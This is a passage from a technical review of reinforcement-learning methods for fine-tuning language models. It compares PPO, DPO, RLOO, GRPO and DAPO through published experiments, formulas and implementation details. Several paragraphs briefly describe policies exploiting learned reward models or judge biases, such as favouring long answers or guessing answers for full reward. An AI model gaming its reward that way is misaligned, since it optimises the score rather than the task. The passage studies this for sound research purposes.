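The dialogue results are quite different. The three techniques together raised PPO's score from 0.706 to 0.718, while DPO scored 0.611. PPO was therefore already well ahead of DPO on dialogue before this tuning. That baseline wasn't naive, though, since the team had built it on DeepSpeed-Chat with GAE and value clipping.

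PPO's lead was smaller in direct comparisons. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, a gap that could be due to chance. Human evaluators preferred PPO in 45% of cases and DPO in 29%.

On CodeContests, with ten submissions allowed per problem, PPO solved 22.4% of problems, SFT solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none because its model wrote meaningless code snippets. DPO's zero looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. On APPS, PPO did slightly worse than SFT with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the paper's abstract is wrong to claim that PPO beat other methods in all cases.

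#### Why DPO can drift towards unseen responses

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for DPO's failures. For each pair of responses, DPO's loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. This ratio grows fourfold if the preferred response's probability doubles and the other's halves. It also grows fourfold, giving the same loss, if the preferred response falls to half its original probability and the other falls to an eighth. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be ones that nobody compared.

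Their example has three responses. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and never produces C, and the data contains one comparison, in which A beats B. A policy that gives A 10%, B 0% and C 90% minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't learn this policy, because it samples from the policy it is training, and the KL penalty for producing C would be infinite.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so PPO's protection is only partial. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million, the policy's KL would be about 12. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these experiments, the penalty would be 1.2 points of reward, which a reward model that badly overrated C could outweigh. Still, PPO measures drift on the responses the policy currently writes, while DPO measures it only on the stored pairs.

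### An average lead of 0.7 points

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these tests. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model separately with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets. For PPO, it used a reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs. Before this training, the SFT model averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

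| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. The safety lead came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two were within 0.7 points of each other on safety.

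Changing one training setting lowered PPO's average by almost as much as its average lead. When the team generated responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The 61.7 is also half a point below the 62.2 in the table, although the paper describes the two setups as the same. Some of the differences between methods may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

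### Tuning, reward models, fresh data and judges

The teams did not tune the two methods equally:

| Comparison | Tuning of PPO | Tuning of DPO | Result on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Settings tuned on a simpler sentiment task | Almost none | DPO ahead on summaries |
| Dubois and colleagues | Advantage normalization, KL coefficient, choice of checkpoint | One setup reported | Tie in simulation |
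| Xu and colleagues | Three techniques, $\beta$, choice of checkpoint | Batch size, $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 | PPO clearly ahead |
| Ivison and colleagues | KL coefficient, batch size, number of passes | $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1, learning rate | PPO slightly ahead |

Ivison and colleagues found that DPO worked best with $\beta = 0.01$, a fifth of the smallest value that Xu and colleagues tried. The best value depends on the model and data, but a wider search might have narrowed the lead that Xu and colleagues found for PPO. Apart from the tie in simulation, PPO's lead was smallest in the study that searched DPO's settings most widely. The studies are few and cover different tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive.

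PPO's result also depends on the reward model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the Tülu model's average from 62.2 to 62.8, which increased the lead over DPO on UltraFeedback from 1.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The overall gain was surprisingly small given how much better the larger reward model was at picking the best of 16 answers. PPO also worked with a weaker KL penalty when it used the larger reward model, so that model may be easier to tune against. These results don't show how PPO would do with a 350-million-parameter reward model, the size used in DeepSpeed-Chat's low-cost runs.

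#### Fresh responses

Xu and colleagues used a dataset about safe answers to test how much training on old responses hurts DPO. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses first, to bring it closer to the data, raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. The team then ran DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new responses and a reward model chose the better ones. This raised the rate to 99.9%, slightly above PPO, although the answers were less helpful.

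On ordinary dialogue, the same approach raised DPO's score from 0.611 to 0.678, which closed more than half of the gap to PPO's 0.718. Old data seems to explain a large part of DPO's deficit on chat. Fresh data may also help explain DPO's success with Llama 3, for which Meta kept renewing the preference data.

On code, DPO run in rounds on fresh data still scored below SFT at every model size. The model wrote five programs per problem, but when all five failed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. So on hard problems, DPO was again learning from text that the model would not have written.

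#### Judges that prefer long answers

A judge's preference for long summaries can decide a close comparison. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 liked long, repetitive summaries more than people did. They had it compare DPO's summaries with PPO's using two prompts. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. People chose DPO 58% of the time.

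In AlpacaFarm, PPO more than doubled the average length of answers, from 278 to 637 characters. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but the team capped answers at 300 tokens, so we read it as characters.) Human and simulated judges both preferred longer answers. People preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model to ChatGPT, which had instructions to stay under 1,000 characters. In a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, and the PPO model won 44%.

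*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DPO can also exploit response length, so length bias doesn't always help PPO. Ivison and colleagues' result is less susceptible to this bias because most of their benchmarks aren't scored by a judge's preference between answers. AlpacaEval 2 is scored that way but corrects for length, and PPO still led DPO on it by 3.4 points on average.

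Correcting for length leaves another bias. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels and is also AlpacaEval's judge, so a policy that optimises harder against the reward model gets closer to the responses GPT-4 rates highly. When Ivison and colleagues extended PPO to three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but the score for following precise instructions peaked after half a pass and the mathematics score after one.

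### Better data gained more than PPO

Ivison and colleagues also trained DPO models on 14 preference datasets. Their average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread more than 13 times PPO's average lead. That spread overstates the benefit of good data, because the worst dataset left the model well below SFT. In a fairer comparison, using equal amounts of two reasonable datasets, switching from Anthropic's human-labelled data to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 3.2 points, from 57.8 to 61.0. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets by at least 2.3 points.

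The way ratings were combined mattered as much as the algorithm. GPT-4 had given each UltraFeedback response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the better response by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised DPO by 0.7 points, from 60.3 to 61.0, without changing the responses themselves.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports this emphasis on data. With the DPO procedure held fixed, a carefully selected mixture of existing preference data beat larger individual datasets. But the algorithm still matters, since PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, was as large as on any other.

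### Online DPO and later overviews

Since the age of the data explains part of DPO's deficit, developers can keep its loss and replace the stored pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, which repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt with the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
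4. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Online DPO has no critic and no GAE, so it avoids much of what makes PPO hard to implement. Bringing back a separate reward model also makes sense, because DPO's implicit reward ranked summaries less accurately in Hugging Face's tests. But online DPO saves less time over PPO than standard DPO does, because it still has to generate responses, which took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs.

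Recent advice still relies heavily on the 2024 experiments. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the comparison nuanced, citing Xu and colleagues for PPO's advantage and Ivison and colleagues for the claim that DPO can match PPO when the data is good. That claim doesn't fit Ivison and colleagues' results, in which PPO led by 1.2 points on the best data and the gap was smallest on Anthropic's data. The overview recommends SimPO as the default, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and corrects for length. It reserves PPO for teams whose preference data has gaps, or who want abilities beyond that data and can afford four to eight times the training cost.

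The 2025 survey mentioned above names noisy labels as the main barrier to replacing PPO on large datasets. AlpacaFarm gives some reason to doubt this, since DPO tied with PPO in its experiments even though a quarter of the labels had been flipped. These later works help specify when to choose each method, but they don't overturn the earlier evidence of a modest PPO advantage on chat.

### What DPO projects gave up and what they saved

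For Tülu 2, we can estimate the loss directly. At 13 billion parameters, DPO raised the SFT model's average by 4.2 points. PPO on the same data raised it by 5.4, or by 6.0 with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. DPO therefore delivered 70% to 78% of the improvement. The pattern was similar when the team started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters: DPO gained 2.8 points, and PPO gained 3.6 or 4.5, depending on the reward model. (The paper's text says that DPO did better here, but its own figures show the opposite.)

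Those PPO results came from people who knew which details to copy. They used the EOS penalty, whitened the advantages and initialized the critic from the reward model. Even so, training sometimes collapsed when they made more than one pass over the prompts. In 2023, a team without that knowledge might have got worse results from PPO than from DPO, as Xu and colleagues' first runs on APPS suggest.

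PPO on UltraFeedback took three days on a TPU pod of size 256, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while DPO took 9 hours on a pod of that size or half of it. On pods of equal size, a team could run DPO on nine datasets of similar size in the time it takes to train the reward model and run PPO once. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that finding a better dataset would usually help more than switching to PPO. PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model would also need more than six times as much memory as DPO if the critic were the same size, by the earlier estimate.

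So most chat projects that chose DPO probably lost a point or two on broad benchmarks, which was a sensible choice if their data still had room to improve. The developers of Llama 3 and Tülu 3 may have lost nothing, since PPO did no better in their trials. The case for PPO is stronger for mathematics and code. Ivison and colleagues also used PPO to train on problems without preference labels. With prompts from a school mathematics training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Standard DPO can't learn from such prompts until somebody has collected and compared answers to them.

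## Did simpler reinforcement learning methods remove the need for unpublished know-how?

Many of the details that PPO users had to recover concern how to initialize the critic, how long to train it alone, and how much the advantages should rely on it. Critic-free methods such as RLOO and GRPO don't need those details and, unlike standard DPO, still train on fresh responses. TRL lists RLOO and GRPO as stable trainers and PPO as experimental. But when open teams used GRPO in 2025 to try to reproduce the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, one fell far short of the published result and suspected that the paper had left out important details.

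### The case against the critic and clipping

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, argued that PPO guards against damage from noisy updates, which is hardly a problem for fine-tuned language models. In robotics and games, policies usually start from random weights, and one noisy update can ruin them. A language model has already been through pretraining and SFT, and at each position it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The team therefore expected noisy updates to do little harm and an inaccurate critic to do more.

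They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with Anthropic's dialogue data. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic made no meaningful difference, since PPO had been clipping less than 5% of the loss.

They then treated the whole response as a single action, because the reward model only scores whole responses. This leaves REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which updates the policy along

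$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score minus the KL penalty, $b$ is a baseline and $\nabla_\phi$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the original summaries or with the preferred answers in the dialogue data:

| Method | Critic? | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
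|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | No | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO with $\lambda = 1$, no clipping or ratio | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Removing the critic by itself gained little. REINFORCE beat the stripped-down PPO, which still used a critic as its baseline, by only 0.3 to 3 points. Stripping PPO down gained up to 20 points, and generating several responses per prompt brought a further gain. The results are therefore stronger evidence against setting $\lambda$ below 1 than against using a critic.

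PPO's 32.0% on Llama looks like the result of a failed run. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. In most of the experiments described so far, PPO made answers longer. Ahmadian and colleagues don't explain why it didn't here. They also didn't use human judges or study overoptimization, which dropping the critic does not prevent.

Removing the critic certainly saves memory. By the earlier estimate, PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models needs 252 GB, or 140 GB without the critic.

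### The RLOO and GRPO advantages

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates $k$ responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Leaving out $R_i$ makes the baseline independent of the response it is subtracted from, so it reduces noise without biasing the gradient. If $\bar R$ is the average of all $k$ rewards, the others add up to $k\bar R - R_i$, and the advantage becomes

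$$A_i = R_i - \frac{k\bar R - R_i}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big)$$

A programmer who includes $R_i$ in the average by mistake therefore only shrinks every advantage by the same factor.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) writes the formula out in full, with $G$ for the number of responses:

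$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(R_j - \bar R\big)^2}$$

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets the first and last answers right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
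| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In this group, GRPO's advantages are 1.5 times RLOO's. If only one answer had been right, they would be 1.73 times as large, because of the extra weight GRPO gives lopsided groups, described earlier. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, whose developers consider this extra weight a bias and divide by a fixed constant instead.

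A small detail from OpenAI's 2019 code, how the standard deviation is computed, also affects this formula. PyTorch's default divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$, which would turn the advantages of 1 and −1 into 0.87 and −0.87. The difference was negligible in OpenAI's large batches, but it is 13% in a group of four. It probably still does little harm, because it scales every group of the same size equally.

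GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Like RLOO, it gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a 2,000-token solution fails because of one wrong step near the end, training penalizes the correct steps before it as much as the wrong one. A good critic could distinguish the correct steps from the wrong one, which is why some teams kept trying to make PPO work for reasoning.

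### PPO and ReMax on summaries and dialogue

ReMax, another method without a critic, uses the reward of one extra response as its baseline. For that response, the policy always picks its most probable token. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, ran both PPO and ReMax as starting points for a method of their own, so they had little reason to favour either. These are the win rates over the SFT model:

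| Task and model | PPO, GPT-4 as judge | ReMax, GPT-4 as judge | PPO, reward model as judge | ReMax, reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 71.2% | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 69.6% |
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 66.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 66.8% | 69.8% | 71.4% |

PPO and RLOO were never more than 1.1 points apart with GPT-4 as the judge. The gaps were larger when reward models did the scoring, but they didn't always favor the same method. PPO had trailed RLOO by 7 to 32 points in *Back to Basics*, and the way it was tuned there may partly explain that gap. For short responses, teams seem to lose nothing by dropping the critic.

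### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for this kind of reasoning with the usual PPO settings. A program gave each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer −1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

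Since the program didn't take length into account, the team examined the advantages and found they were higher for earlier tokens. They attribute this to the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model, which tends to score unfinished text lower the shorter it is, as in the example from Hugging Face's summarization study.

A critic with these weights predicts slightly more reward after each token, so the temporal-difference errors are positive whether or not the tokens were good. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, these rises alone give a token 100 positions from the end an advantage of about 0.20, and a token 10 positions from the end only 0.08. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and the team attributes the shorter answers to this. It might also explain PPO's 16-token answers in *Back to Basics*, though nobody has tested that.

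The decay in GAE then keeps the critic from recovering, because the critic's training target includes the advantage. For a token 100 positions from the end, the final reward enters that target with a weight of

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

Over thousands of tokens, early positions receive practically no information about whether the answer was right.

Yuan and colleagues propose two repairs:

- **Value pretraining.** Keep the policy fixed, train the critic on its responses with $\lambda = 1$ until the critic's error is low, and start later runs from that saved critic. This resembles the critic-first training in PPO-max.
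- **Decoupled GAE.** Use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller value, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages.

With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share of AIME problems solved at the first attempt was:

| Version | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With about 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. A critic can therefore be worth having on long responses, but only if developers know how to train it. No run combined decoupled GAE with an untrained critic, so we don't know whether both repairs are necessary.

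Accuracy also depended on the amount of value pretraining. After 100 steps of PPO, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. This may explain why freezing the policy for 25 steps made results worse in an experiment described earlier. The critic's error dropped quickly at first, as its predictions reached the right range, and then fell slowly. The team thinks the critic doesn't learn which tokens are useful until the slow phase, which a short warmup would miss.

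However, they overstate the case for decoupled GAE when they argue that any critic can be plugged into the policy gradient without adding bias. That is true of the baseline, but with $\lambda$ below 1 the estimated returns also contain the critic's predictions, so a wrong critic still biases the update.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero's plain PPO

In the same month, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported stable PPO training on the same base model without either repair. The team, from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, skipped SFT and used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47.0% that DeepSeek had reported for its own training of that base model. Training took a tenth as many steps, but steps can differ in size, so it didn't necessarily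 use a tenth of the compute.

The two PPO results can be reconciled because *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s settings avoid both faults that Yuan and colleagues found. Its critic started from the base model with a new output layer, since there was no reward model to copy. With $\lambda = 1$, the final reward reached every token at full strength. When the team tried $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable.

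This "vanilla PPO" made exactly one policy update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had no effect. That reduces it to a policy gradient with a learned baseline, almost the same as the stripped-down PPO that Ahmadian and colleagues tested. Its success supports their view of clipping and $\lambda$, and shows that a critic can be harmless or even useful under those conditions.

The teams disagree about the policy's $\lambda$. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.99 to 1 reduced accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%. Batch size could explain the disagreement. Open-Reasoner-Zero generated 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, and averaging over 8,192 responses removes much of the noise that $\lambda = 1$ adds.

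### How DAPO closed the gap to DeepSeek's result

GRPO has no critic to get wrong, yet the first attempts to repeat DeepSeek's result with it also failed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, started from the same Qwen2.5 model and scored 30 on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO, 17 points below DeepSeek. They wrote that "critical training details may have been omitted" from DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. They then changed GRPO step by step:

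| Change, in the order added | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize very long responses gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 | 1 |
| Replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

The program had given a negative reward to any response cut off at the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving these responses out of the loss made training much steadier. The rule for Reddit summaries was almost the opposite, giving −1 to any response without an EOS token. The rules differ because a good summary fits into 53 tokens, while a hard problem may need more tokens than the limit allows.

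The team later replaced the abrupt penalty with a gradual one. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the deduction then rises linearly to 1 point at 20,480 tokens.

With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops a token at 1% probability from rising past 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Rare tokens, which might open up a new line of reasoning, can therefore gain little probability, and the policy soon writes nearly identical answers. The team raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it could push rare tokens' probabilities to zero.

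**Equal token weights.** GRPO averages the loss within each response first and then across responses. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,900, each token in the short one counts 19 times as much. As a result, GRPO only weakly discourages long stretches of gibberish. Averaging over all tokens at once gives each token the same weight. This change raised the score by only one point, but the team found that response length grew in a healthier way.

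If all 16 answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. This happens more often as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all 16 answers right about 19% of the time. The program therefore drops these prompts and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results.

The final score is above DeepSeek's and took half as many steps. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek used the same changes, since its training data isn't public and could account for some of the gap. The gain from each change is also uncertain, because the DAPO team added the changes in one fixed order and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one point is less than a third of a problem. Results with plain GRPO vary too. Yuan and colleagues had got 38.9 with it on the same exam two weeks earlier.

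### Correcting for a different generating program

Removing the critic doesn't help when the generating program and the training program assign different probabilities to the same token. Experiments described earlier showed that this mismatch can make critic-free training collapse. The mismatch makes training off-policy, meaning that the responses come from a different policy than the one being updated. Feng Yao and colleagues named the problem in the title of an August 2025 post, *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model, cites the post.

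Importance weights can correct for this. Let $\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$ be the probability that the generating program gave a token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ the probability that the training program gives it with the same parameters. The program multiplies the token's loss by

$$w_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},\; C\right)$$

where $C$ is a cap on the weight. Without the cap, the weights restore the right average. Suppose that the generating program picks a certain token 20% of the time and the training program would pick it 25% of the time. In 100 samples, the token appears about 20 times with a weight of 1.25 and counts as 25. The other tokens appear 80 times with an average weight of 0.9375 and count as 75.

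PPO's own probability ratio is an importance weight too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains that it corrects for the gap between the policy that collected the data and the policy being updated. If the training program recomputes the old probabilities, the ratio corrects only for the updates since the rollout, and $w_t$ has to correct for the gap between the generator and the training program. If the ratio uses the generator's probabilities directly, it corrects for both, but rounding errors can then trigger the clip, as in the earlier example.

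Weighting each token separately is still an approximation, because the text before it also came from the generating program. The exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a response, but this product quickly becomes too noisy to use. If the log probabilities differ by a random error of about 0.02 per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is typically off by 0.63, which changes the response's weight by a factor of 1.9. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor is 7.4. The cap limits the effect of extreme weights but leaves some of the bias.

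### Tests of the new tricks

By mid-2025, developers faced contradictory advice on GRPO, much as they had on PPO two years earlier. *Tricks or Traps?*, by Liu and colleagues, lists some of the conflicts. GRPO compares rewards within a group, while a rival called REINFORCE++ normalizes over the whole batch. Dr. GRPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and DAPO averages the loss per token rather than per response, as GRPO does. Liu's co-authors include Huang, who led the reproductions of OpenAI's work, and Jian Hu of OpenRLHF.

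*Tricks or Traps?* also tested two of DAPO's changes separately. Raising the upper clipping limit helped models that had already been through alignment training, and small models kept improving as the limit rose. Ignoring cut-off responses helped on short and medium-length reasoning but did little for long reasoning. This conflicts with DAPO's six-point gain, although the models in *Tricks or Traps?* were much smaller and had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The paper's preferred recipe beat both GRPO and DAPO. In its baseline runs, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of aligned models by only about 2%, so no trick could have made much difference there.

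The newest studies haven't settled whether GRPO needs clipping. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed the PPO-style constraints and kept only the group-relative advantage. Training remained stable, and the simpler version beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks were independent, the simpler one would still win at least 17 about one time in eight, so the result is better evidence that clipping was unnecessary than that it was harmful. Using only positive advantages made training unstable, as did using raw rewards without a baseline.

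*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) instead adds limits. PPO's one-sided clip doesn't limit the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one when the token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen, so a ratio of 10 makes the downward push ten times as strong. This is a bigger problem in GRPO, which gives every token the advantage of the whole response instead of estimating one for each token as PPO does, so a few such tokens can suppress useful reasoning steps. Bounding the ratio in every case gave better results than GRPO on mathematics problems and about the same as DAPO. It also increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which fell during ordinary GRPO training.

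Both findings could be right. If a program makes one or two updates per batch, ratios stay near 1 and clipping rarely matters, as Ahmadian and colleagues found. With more updates, or with mismatched programs, large ratios become common and the missing limit matters more.

Implementations still differ in 2026. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) uses GRPO with an extra limit of 3 on the ratio for negative advantages. It also averages the loss per response so that long responses don't outweigh short ones, an approach that DAPO's developers rejected. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that developers had repeatedly seen GRPO's division by the standard deviation stabilise training before anyone had explained why.

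### Details that disappeared and details that changed

Comparing the PPO details with their critic-free counterparts shows how little of the know-how belonged to the critic alone:

| Detail in PPO | Without a critic |
|---|---|
| The critic's starting weights, early training, learning rate and value clipping | Gone |
| $\lambda$ in GAE | Gone |
| Whitening of advantages | Normalize by group or by batch, with or without the standard deviation |
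| Score of −1 for a missing EOS token | Ignore cut-off responses or penalize length gradually |
| One clipping range | Separate upper and lower limits, sometimes a further bound |
| Reward model's scale and zero point | Same for chat; for checkable answers, rules for reading the answer |
| Temperature, padding, dropout, Adam's constant | Same |
| Matching log probabilities | Same |

Checkable answers remove the need for a learned reward model, but the program that reads the answers can also make mistakes. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite its problems so that every answer was a whole number. One answer, for example, changed from $11 - 2\sqrt6$ to 19, the sum of the three numbers in it. Open-Reasoner-Zero left out multiple-choice questions and proofs. Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false problems, because a model can reason badly, guess the right answer and still get the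 full reward.

Simpler methods still use a reward model to train chat models, so they inherit its faults. Teams training reasoning models could drop the KL penalty because they scored answers with rules, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues, who trained on human preferences, still call the penalty crucial because the model's text becomes less coherent without it.

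Much more of this know-how is now public. Hugging Face's first list of PPO details appeared eleven months after ChatGPT. DeepSeek published its R1 paper in January 2025, and by the end of March the DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero teams had released their code, data and settings.

Readers still need the code. The Open-Reasoner-Zero paper gives the range for the critic's random initial output weights as $-\sqrt5$ to $\sqrt5$. This is probably a mistake, because $\sqrt5$ is a setting in PyTorch's default initialization, which draws weights between about −0.014 and 0.014 for a layer this wide. Anyone who followed the paper would draw the weights from a range about 160 times too wide.
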